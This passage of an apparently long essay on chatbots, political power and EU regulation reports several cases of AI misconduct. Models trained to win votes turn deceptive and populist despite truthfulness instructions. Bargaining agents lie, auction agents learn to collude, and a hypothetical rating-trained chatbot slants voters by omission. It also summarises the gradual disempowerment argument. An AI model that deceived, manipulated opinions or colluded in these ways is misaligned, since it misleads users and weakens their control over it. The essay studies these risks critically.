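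The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made a different objection in a 1981 essay. She admired Foucault's studies of everyday practices but argued that he had set aside the question of which forms of power are legitimate, while writing as though some of them ought to be fought. "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" she asked, and found no answer in his work. Someone who complains about a chatbot's slant has the same difficulty. If every wording shapes its readers, it isn't clear what is wrong with the chatbot's, or why a slant to the right or a careful centrism would be better.

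Foucault retells Bentham's suggestion that one could raise some children under constant supervision to believe that two and two make four, and others to believe that the moon is a cheese. Both groups undergo the same discipline. Objecting only to the second group's upbringing requires a standard of truth or some idea of what children are owed, and an analysis of discipline provides neither. Similarly, a chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines may use the same means as one that nudges someone towards supporting higher taxes.

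Late in his life Foucault partly answered this objection. In a 1984 interview he distinguished power relations, which the people in them can alter or reverse, from states of domination, in which the relations have become fixed and leave hardly any room for freedom. A critic can therefore check how easily users can reverse their relation to a slanted chatbot. A user who can see the slant, ask for the opposite case and move to a chatbot that leans the other way is in a reversible relation. If the available chatbots all lean alike and no single reply reveals it, the relation is harder to reverse. Fraser could still ask why reversible relations are better. The republican argument that Maas applies to AI provides a reason, since it starts from the claim that people should not live under power they can't control. Foucault declined to start from any such claim, so his readers have to supply their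 own.

One objection to Foucault's account is that if power is everywhere, saying that something exercises power doesn't distinguish it from anything else. Dictionaries, schoolteachers and Wikipedia also settle which words are ordinary. If they all exercise power, then chatbots do too, but that doesn't tell us whether something has gone wrong. The usual reply is that Foucault assumed power exists and asked how it works. One can then ask how many people depend on a source, how easily they can see its slant, and what happens to someone who departs from the norm. A chatbot does differ from a dictionary on these questions, since a dictionary prints the same entry for everybody and any reviewer can check it. This is a good reply, but its force comes mostly from these comparisons, which Lukes could make without Foucault's theory.

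Foucault denied that anyone directs the strategy of power as a whole, but he insisted that people pursue explicit tactics within it. His account therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot's slant is nobody's doing, though executives may also find it convenient to use talk of power without a holder to say so. xAI altered Grok's politics by changing its instructions, and Potter and colleagues reduced the lean in two Llama models by adjusting the models' internal activity. Once a company has measured its model's slant and has a tool like this, leaving the slant alone is a decision, and Lukes's questions about what the company foresaw and could have done apply. They apply less easily to the raters' idea of a kind answer, or to the words that journalists and teachers were using before any chatbot learned from them.

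## AI systems competing for votes and attention, and the power of structures

A company that has measured its chatbot's political slant can correct it, so leaving the slant alone is a decision. But the company may say it has no real choice, because a rival with a more pleasing product would take its users. If every company can say this, each can blame the others for a change in political wants that none of them intended.

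El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of this kind of pressure by training language models to win over simulated voters, shoppers and social media users. In most of the tests, the models' messages became more deceptive or inflammatory. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves every competitor worse off.

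### Training a model to win votes

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the election task, a model read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. GPT-4o-mini played twenty voters with different life stories, who each read both statements, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the statement most voters preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. A second method also trained the model to predict the voters' thoughts.

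El and Zou measured the gain by comparing the trained model's statements with the original model's, using 1,024 candidates who had not appeared in training. They then used GPT-4o to check each statement for disinformation and for populist rhetoric, such as language that sets "us" against a corrupt or dangerous "them". All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Win rate against the original | Statements with disinformation | Populist statements |
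|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 5.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, trained on preferred statements | 52.4 | 7.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen, trained on voters' thoughts as well | 53.0 | 7.2 | 29.9 |
| Llama, original | – | 5.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama, trained on preferred statements | 54.2 | 6.4 | 24.5 |
| Llama, trained on voters' thoughts as well | 54.9 | 6.4 | 25.0 |

The study's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The gain in votes comes from Llama, and the other two figures come from Qwen. In the version of Llama that gained 4.9 points, disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent and populism by 8.5 per cent. These are relative increases from fairly low levels. In every 1,000 statements, about 13 more contained disinformation and about 20 more were populist.

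Before training, Llama or Qwen wrote of a "defender of our Constitution" in a statement for one candidate. After training, the model wrote of an assault on the Constitution by "the radical progressive left". The models wrote this way even though their instructions were to stay truthful and keep to the facts they had.

Disinformation didn't always increase with popularity. In the social media task, it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. But it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent of Llama's posts, even as they became more popular.

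Training seems to have selected for the populist tone, because it kept the statements that voters chose. El and Zou report that gains in popularity mostly came with more bad behaviour, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

El and Zou also set the two trained versions of each model against each other. The version also trained on voters' thoughts won slightly more often, with win rates of 50.7 per cent for Qwen and 51.6 per cent for Llama. If both campaigns in a real election used the same trained model, each could expect about half the votes, so neither would have an advantage. Both would still put out more populist statements than before, and their pursuit of votes would make the election nastier.

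### How far simulated voters can stand in for real ones

The experiment shows how competition changes what models write. It leaves open whether competition also changes what voters want, because the simulated voters kept the same life stories throughout and nobody measured whether the statements changed their priorities. El and Zou suggest that models that learn what people like could eventually influence those preferences, but they did not test this.

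The researchers repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. Populist rhetoric rose by an average of 19.3 per cent, about twice as much as with the first audience, but election disinformation did not rise on average. The finding about populism is therefore more robust than the one about disinformation.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the 55.9 per cent with simulated shoppers. But someone choosing a watch case has less reason to check a claim than a voter who already dislikes the candidate. El and Zou acknowledge that real people have knowledge that simulated ones lack, and may punish invented claims. A simulated audience may also favour text that resembles its own output.

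Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 statements for populism and the same number for disinformation, so it seems to apply the labels fairly well. But the choice of what to count as bad behaviour also matters, and whether populism belongs on the list is a political question. El and Zou include it because it oversimplifies problems, undermines trust in institutions and divides people, though they accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

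Later, related experiments also used simulated markets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that when AI agents bargained, the better-informed side was systematically dishonest and the other side somewhat credulous. The deception was in offers that went past the point at which the other side should have walked away, and the wording stayed bland, so a test for inflammatory language would have missed it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid against each other and argues that deception wins as they adapt. But in one of its tests of agents that had not yet adapted, models that reason before answering told denser lies without winning more often.

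None of these studies followed real campaigns. The closest evidence from a real market is still the Spanish parties' complaint to Facebook that harsh attacks worked too well to give up. People rather than AI systems wrote those posts, but the parties were describing the same pressure.

### A housing shortage without a culprit

In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes debate whether an outcome that nobody planned can be a matter of power. Their main example is housing. Poor and black residents of older American cities often cannot find decent homes they can afford. Some landlords discriminate, and both theorists agree that these landlords exercise power over the people they turn away.

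Much of the shortage has other causes. During the twentieth century, factories closed or moved, and middle-class white families left for the suburbs, where they could protect the value of their homes and get good public services for low taxes. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed somewhere to live. Nobody coordinated these moves, and most families who left had no wish to harm those who stayed.

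A housing shortage can be partly structural and partly a matter of power. Lukes calls it structural to the extent that it results from many people pursuing their own interests without coordination. It is a matter of power to the extent that identifiable people or groups could have made a difference by acting or by ceasing to act. A state politician who could overturn a suburb's ban on blocks of flats but leaves it in place is powerful in Lukes's sense.

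Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. In her view, the study of power should include any constraint on people's freedom that is significant, social in origin, unequal and remediable, even if no one is to blame for it. For example, American municipalities decide how their land is used, and they spend local taxes on their own residents. This encourages homeowners to solve a problem by pushing it into the next municipality. Hayward wants to examine this arrangement as well as the officials who work within it.

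Her history of mortgages shows that rules can also create wants. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed loans to white buyers if they bought in racially exclusive areas. Identifiable officials made that policy, so Lukes's account fits it. But the policy gave white families a new stake in property values and in who their neighbours were. By 2008, those officials were long gone and no federal agency discriminated in mortgage lending, but homeowners who acted on those interests still helped keep neighbourhoods segregated. Similarly, some X users kept following accounts that its algorithm had led them to, even after the researchers had turned it off.

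### What each side fears

Lukes fears that talk of systems lets powerful people escape responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. *Time* magazine called the disaster a "system failure" on its cover. Yet Warren Evans, a sheriff from Michigan, sent supplies and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for formal requests. A sheriff faces different rules from the Pentagon, so his decision doesn't prove that Rumsfeld could have acted sooner, but it shows why Lukes wants claims like Rumsfeld's checked before anyone accepts them.

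Hayward fears that the search for culprits draws attention away from the rules. She imagines someone defending housing segregation by saying that no bad people caused it. That person could appeal to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that having many small local governments makes people freer, because everyone can move to the place whose taxes and services they like best. Hayward replies that people who can't afford a safe neighbourhood do not prefer a dangerous one. She adds that American courts once acted on a pattern of discriminatory effects but later required proof that an official had intended to discriminate.

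Hayward's idea of political responsibility without fault draws on the political philosopher Iris Young. Young argues that people who contribute to an outcome share this responsibility, even if nobody can work out how much each contributed. The purpose of holding them responsible is to get them to change the outcome together. For example, a family that moved to the suburbs ought to support a fairer zoning law, though it need not feel guilty.

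Lukes accepts that political responsibility differs from blame. He objects only to calling the structure itself a source of power, since people can study and fight unfair rules under another name. He seems right about that, and he and Hayward would probably support many of the same reforms. But the choice of word affects where investigators look. An investigator who follows Lukes may stop once every official has a good excuse, while one who follows Hayward may describe the rules well and never ask who could have changed them. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, criticises both accounts of structure and argues that some real cases fit neither.

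### Officials, structures and fate

The Marxists Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas disagreed over how far structure explains what the state does. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Miliband studied the people who run the state. Poulantzas objected that Miliband had reduced classes and the state to relations between individuals. He saw people as the "bearers" of objective structures, and argued that research into their motives misses why the state acts as it does. Miliband answered that explaining everything by structure turned officials into "the merest functionaries" of the system.

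Lukes thinks the choice between structures and motives is a false one, because research has to study both. He also rejects Poulantzas's definition of power as a class's capacity to realise its objective interests. If we define power as an effect of structure, we can no longer distinguish what someone had to do from what they could have refused to do.

Mills's contrast between power and fate suggests that the boundary between them can move. In a passage from *The Power Elite* (1956) quoted in *C.Wright Mills On*, he argued that as fewer people make decisions and the consequences grow, great events often depend on "the decisions of determinable circles". He thought it fair to make demands on people in those circles who could start changes that would benefit much of society but did not.

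By this standard, competition between AI companies looks less like fate than the housing shortage does. The shortage involved millions of families deciding where to live, while a few companies train the most widely used chatbots, and their managers know one another's products well.

### Rival companies that would each lose by holding back

Suppose two companies have five million users each. Each company can either train its chatbot to win as much approval as possible or hold back. The training costs as much as half a million users pay in a year. If only one company trains its chatbot this way, two million users move to it from the other. The table shows each company's yearly income minus any training cost, in units of what one million users pay in a year.

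| | Rival holds back | Rival trains for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Company trains for approval | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns 1.5 million more by training for approval. Both therefore do it, and each earns 4.5 million when both could have earned 5 million. If approval-seeking chatbots also harden their users' political views, the political wants of ten million people may change even though neither company cares about politics.

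Lukes holds that people are powerless if they are so constrained that they can't act otherwise. A company that holds back in this example loses two million users but keeps three million. That is a serious loss, but the company can still choose to hold back. A start-up that would go bankrupt has a better excuse, and so does an engineer who would lose her job.

Hayward and Lukes end their dialogue with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the driver who has come to bulldoze his house. The driver says that somebody else would do the job if he were dead, that his orders come from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says. An AI engineer could similarly point to managers, investors and rivals. Lukes would ask whether each person in the chain really had no choice.

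But a company that holds back alone prevents only part of the change in political wants. It protects the three million people who stay, while the other seven million end up with its rival's chatbot. Only the two companies together could have protected all ten million. Lukes's condition for groups is that their members could have organised themselves to act differently, and two companies can meet it far more easily than millions of homeowners can.

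The competitive pressure may also be weaker than in the example. El and Zou's trained models won only 2 to 5 points more of the simulated vote. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study enjoyed a more flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. A company that defends itself by citing competition ought to show how many users it would otherwise lose.

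Hayward would ask why the companies compete for approval when they could compete on accuracy, or on how well users understand an issue after a year. They compete under arrangements that people made and could change: approval costs less to measure, investors reward growth, and a company that never studies its users' opinions has no embarrassing findings to publish.

It is less clear that the arrangements are unequal in Hayward's sense. A housing shortage harms poor tenants and spares rich homeowners, while a flattering chatbot may treat everyone alike. The inequality lies more in who has a say. In *On Power and Responsibility*, Hayward judges power relations by how much the people affected can help shape them. The ten million users in the example can leave, but they have no say in what the companies train for.

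Tiebout's remedy is also to leave, but it has an extra weakness when a chatbot has hardened a user's opinions, because the user may then prefer that chatbot. A homeowner who dislikes a suburb's schools, by contrast, can judge them by standards that did not come from the suburb.

In *A conversation on power and republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit agree that many inequalities are unintended effects of social structure and still matter to anyone who wants to prevent domination. They add that people come to see some structures, including private property, as part of the natural order, which makes them harder to challenge. People could easily come to see competition for users the same way. On Young's account, the managers, engineers and investors would share a duty to change the terms of that competition, and perhaps users who reward flattery would too.

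### Could an agreement or a law change the outcome?

If both companies in the example kept a promise not to train for approval, each would earn 5 a year instead of 4.5. But either could earn 6.5 by secretly breaking the promise. Suppose the other company finds out after a year and then trains for approval too. The company that cheated earns 6.5 in the first year and 4.5 in every later year. After four years it has earned 20, the same as if it had kept its promise, and from then on it is behind. If discovery takes two years, it stays ahead until the end of the eighth year. The agreement therefore depends on patient managers and quick detection. Rivals could test each other's chatbots for flattery fairly easily, but a slow change in users' political views would be much harder to detect.

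A law could remove the incentive to train for approval by imposing a yearly fine. A fine equal to two million users' fees would reduce the income from such training to 4.5 million users' fees if the rival held back and 2.5 million if the rival did not. Holding back would then earn more in both cases. The fine would have to exceed 1.5 million users' fees, and the regulator would have to detect violations.

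Governments have settled contests between companies before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which ended a conflict between railways over the width of their tracks. Track width was easier to regulate in one respect, because once most railways use the same gauge, a company that adopts it can run its trains on other lines. An AI company would still gain from breaking a rule against training for approval, so the regulator would have to keep monitoring companies.

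Private companies can set rules too. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job, but they found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement. The refusal would not stop a determined campaign, which could retrain a downloadable model as El and Zou did. The operator of an online marketplace may have more control. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) criticises earlier work for either diagnosing dishonest AI agents or retraining them, and focuses on the incentives that a marketplace operator can set. It also cites evidence that AI agents learn to collude when they meet repeatedly in auctions. Cooperation between competitors can hurt the public, and AI companies could use an agreement to keep out a new rival as well as to protect users.

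Lukes's view implies that a regulator that could change the outcome has power over it. He writes that people who could help to remedy a constraint they did not cause are to that extent "responsible and thus powerful". Suppose a regulator has the authority to impose the fine and good evidence that the chatbots are hardening opinions, but does nothing. For Lukes, the regulator then exercises power over users' wants by failing to act. Pressure from industry, or the fear that companies will move abroad, would limit that power without removing it.

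Lukes's phrase makes power sound like a consequence of responsibility, which cannot be right in general. An agency with a legal duty to protect voters but no authority to inspect a chatbot or fine its maker would be responsible but nearly powerless. Lukes avoids this result by also requiring that the person be in a position to help, but then an agency's power comes from its ability to help, much as Morriss would say. In this case, the legislature that could give the agency its authority is a better candidate for the holder of power.

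### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the structural argument much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think competition could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no person or AI system planned it.

They argue that these institutions serve people's interests now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work and thinking. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has reason to educate and listen to them, while states funded by oil revenue often listen less. If AI systems do most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to those that give it up. The winners can then use their profits to influence law and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect themselves through either.

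The part about culture is most relevant to political wants. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as AI systems produce and pass on more of what people read and watch. Such systems could also try many more versions of a political story and keep those that spread best, which might produce more polarising stories. El and Zou's experiment is a small example of that selection, but it does not show whether the process would escape human control.

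Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with the authority to control AI's influence on culture would gain influence over how its citizens understand the world. A regulator who limited how chatbots could change political wants would face this problem, because someone would have to decide which changes were acceptable. Among other measures, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content people still create and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

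In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson replies that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. People would still own capital and receive the income from it. A small number of companies and states lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders of these companies and states would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Davidson doubts that these leaders would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

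He does accept that an elite could let competition run its course and so disempower everyone else without seeking power. This matters for Lukes's view because if a small group can see where competition is leading and could stop it, the outcome is not fate in Mills's sense, even if every member only wanted to keep up with the others.

Davidson is less persuasive about culture. He expects people who consume harmful material to do visibly badly, so others will copy those who are flourishing. This might hold for a feed that ruins people's sleep. But someone whose political views have hardened need not look or feel any worse off, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want. Consumers can't provide an independent check on a culture that helped form their standards.

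Jedlička instead objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America has contested the use of AI and demanded rules to protect its members. Jedlička adds that Mills and others had already criticised theories of social systems for neglecting conflict and human agency. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance to make it harder.

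The history of resistance is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people passively accept losing their livelihoods, though it is less reassuring about political wants. The textile workers knew what they were losing to the machines, and screenwriters can see when a studio wants to replace them. But a voter who has gradually come to care more about immigration after a year of using a chatbot may have no grievance to organise around.

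## European law that counts effects as well as aims

A regulator does not have to wait for a complaint, so it can act on behalf of voters who have no grievance. Two European Union laws allow this in some cases even when no company meant to change anyone's mind. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to look for and reduce harm that their services might do to elections and public debate.

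### Four conditions for a ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans a system only if it meets four conditions. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition.

The ban applies only if someone makes the system available in the EU or uses it there. It covers both the company that makes a chatbot and a business that deploys it.

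The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include flashing an image too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit people's biases, weaknesses or circumstances, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.

The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. Behaviour is materially distorted if the technique appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators usually consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, and they can act before any distortion occurs if the evidence shows that it is likely.

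Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Regulators weigh how severe the harm is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Bruises are not severe enough to count. A well-being chatbot would meet the harm requirement if it persuaded people to exercise without rest and one of them could be expected to have a heart attack. Wider harm to society can make a case more serious, but the effects on individuals must still be significant.

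### Whose purpose counts?

The first draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques in systems meant to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later revisions added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as systems that change behaviour without being meant to. The final text is hard to reconcile with itself, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation, while the condition about distortion can be met by an effect that nobody intended.

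*Recital 29*, the paragraph of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, says that a company need not intend to cause significant harm for the ban to apply. But it also says that regulators may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. This implies that an intention to distort still matters, even if regulators can often assume it. The ban clearly covers a company that exploits lonely users to sell them more, without wishing them any harm, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that never meant to influence anyone.

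The guidelines resolve the difficulty by locating the purpose in the technique or the system. Manipulative techniques are either designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because people rate it higher during training when it does. This is close to Pepp and her colleagues' account of manipulation without intention.

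The Commission does not treat "merely incidental" manipulation as purposeful, as long as the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The contrast between learned and incidental manipulation resembles the one between selected effects and side effects. However, the condition about precautions means that an incidental effect could count as "purposeful" because the company was careless, which is a strange use of the word.

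A court might not accept this reading. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Commission writes that the AI Act's prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A judge who followed that advice could decide that "purposefully" requires human intent.

### A duty to look for harm

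The DSA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) avoids this problem because it regulates risks rather than techniques. Articles 34 and 35 apply to platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the risks that arise from the design of their services, including their algorithms, or from how people use those services. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

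The systemic risks covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which covers elections, describes these services as important venues for "shaping public opinion and voter behaviour". The law does not define systemic risk in general terms, as the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out. It relies on a list of categories, companies' self-assessments and independent audits.

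If these rules had applied in January 2018, Facebook would probably have had to consider how its ranking change might affect elections before launching it. Lukes leaves open when a company may stop looking for such effects, but the rules require a designated platform to look again every year.

Companies and regulators have so far done less than the law's wording suggests. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections and civic discourse in the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first report of the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, for covering only risks that had already materialised. Such a report would miss effects such as a slow change in political wants.

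### Enforcement up to December 2026

The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, and regulators could enforce it from that August. The Future of Privacy Forum found that by early 2026 no regulator had announced any action under the ban or the Act's other prohibitions, and that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many national authorities.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 concentrated some of that responsibility in the Commission's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the office now supervises most chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, as well as AI systems inside very large platforms. The office can inspect companies' premises and fine them. The summary of the amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*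 (2026) lists no change to the ban on manipulation.

The amendments did ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which defines the banned systems by what they generate and does not mention purpose. Lawmakers can leave purpose out when the output is wrong in itself. This is harder for political influence, because changing someone's opinion of a party is not wrong in itself.

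Regulators have used the DSA more. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a press release of 6 November 2026, the European Commission argues that when users show interest in sadness or body image, the feed recommends more of the same. The case concerns mental health, but it targets how the feed ranks videos. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want.

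TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). It can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue. This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the company has not yet faced far-reaching consequences. In July the Commission had made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook over addictive design, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

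Another investigation of TikTok bears more directly on political wants. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024 after reports that TikTok had amplified posts in favour of one candidate, Călin Georgescu. The Commission then opened proceedings that focus on TikTok's recommender systems, according to the digital rights group EFF. But outsiders are suspected of deliberately exploiting the ranking, which differs from a ranking changing voters' wants without anyone intending it.

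Chatbots have also come under the DSA through the platforms that contain them. The Commission is investigating X over Grok, which turned photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what anyone can expect from regulators in more contested cases if they fail in this one. A case about a chatbot's effect on opinions of a political party would be highly contested.

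### A chatbot that turns its users against a party

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. Users tend to rate answers about the fictional Harbour Party more highly when the answers describe its scandals and leave out its good record in local government. The chatbot learns to leave out that record, and nobody at the company notices. Everything it writes about the party is true. After a year, a randomised study finds that using the chatbot lowers people's opinion of the party by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and that some former supporters now vote for a rival.

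| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| **AI Act:** available or in use in the EU | Met |
| **AI Act:** manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguably met |
| **AI Act:** material distortion of a decision | Doubtful |
| **AI Act:** significant harm | Not met |
| **DSA:** very large platform or search engine | Depends on the service |
| **DSA:** foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse or elections | Probably met |
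| **DSA:** failure to assess or reduce the risk | Met if the company never checked |

Training rewarded the omission, which is the manipulative behaviour here. The company might argue that the hostility was incidental because no rating rewarded it, but in the guidelines "incidental" describes the system's manipulative behaviour. The truth of every statement doesn't settle the matter either. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

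A material distortion would be harder to show. Someone who has read only about the scandals is less able to make an informed choice, but most voters also hear about the party elsewhere. A shift of 6 points may have changed very few votes, and regulators might consider it a minor influence.

The case against the company fails because the harm condition is not met. Voting for a rival party does not injure voters, cause them serious psychological problems or cost them a significant sum. The Commission's nearest examples are chatbots that encourage violence against minorities or push vulnerable people towards extremism. If the hostility led to attacks on Harbour Party members, the condition might be met. Without harm of that kind, the ban would not apply even if the company had planned everything that happened.

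Under the DSA, the result depends first on the kind of service the chatbot is. A separate app with 20 million users in the EU would have no duties under Articles 34 and 35, but the same chatbot inside a designated platform would be one of the systems the platform has to assess. In that case, the Commission would not have to identify any voter who had been harmed. A company that never tested the chatbot's political effects would probably be in breach, since it was foreseeable that training on ratings could produce a slant. If it had tested for slant every year, found this one and seriously tried to correct it, it would have a good defence even if some hostility remained.

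### What liability can show about power

Both laws resemble Lukes's test of foreseeability, because they can hold a company responsible for effects it did not intend but could have foreseen. They also make the test less vague, since people who disagree about how much research a platform owed its users can consult Article 34. But lawmakers chose that rule, and could have made it stricter or looser without making any platform more or less powerful.

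Legal duty and power can each exist without the other. An insurer has to pay for a fire it did not start and could not have put out. A platform can breach Article 34 by ignoring a risk to elections, even if its feed never changed anyone's mind. But a platform with 44 million users in the EU avoids obligations it would have with 46 million, though its influence would be almost the same. And the maker of the invented chatbot changed some people's votes without breaking the ban on manipulation.

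The European Commission's latest case concerns harm that other people started. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, it accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Scammers made the advertisements, and Meta presumably did not want its users to lose their savings. But the Commission lists steps Meta could take, such as verifying advertisers and making scams easier to report. If those steps would work, Meta has the power to prevent some of the fraud. The evidence for that power is that the steps are feasible, which would be true even if no law required them.

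Legal duties can still help establish who exercised power, because they produce records. Forst's test of knowing acceptance favours companies that avoid studying their users, but Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess their effects and write down what they find. According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessments had identified some of the problems with its feed. If a platform records that its ranking is changing what voters want and leaves the ranking alone, the platform will find it hard to deny that it accepted the change.

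### Would these rules catch ordinary persuasion?

Rules based on effects may seem to threaten ordinary political argument. A newspaper that exposes a real scandal makes its readers more hostile to the party involved, and a good canvasser changes votes. If an effect on voters were enough to create liability, an AI system that helped the newspaper or the canvasser might break the law by being persuasive.

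The AI Act largely avoids this result, because an effect alone is never enough to bring a system under the ban. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, describing it as transparent, accurate in the information it gives and compatible with people judging for themselves. Even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is allowed, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. But much of the protection for persuasion comes from the requirement of significant harm, which also means that the ban does not cover the Harbour Party case. The Commission's description of persuasion would not protect everyone by itself, because under it a persuasive AI system should explain its objectives, and few human campaigners do that.

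The objection is stronger against the DSA, which requires neither a manipulative technique nor significant harm to an individual. Somebody could regard a true and damaging news story as having a negative effect on civic discourse. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the EU's answer is that the law does not rule on individual posts and that excessive moderation is itself a risk. Article 34, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, also lists harm to freedom of expression and to media pluralism among the risks. A platform that suppressed the story to protect itself would therefore create another risk that it had to assess.

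This is a good answer for the kind of changes regulators want from TikTok, because giving less weight to viewing time and more to users' stated preferences does not require anyone to decide which opinions are healthy. It is less convincing for the chatbot. Correcting its responses about the Harbour Party means deciding how much of a fair response should cover the scandals and how much should cover the party's record in local government, and Article 34 does not specify who should decide that.
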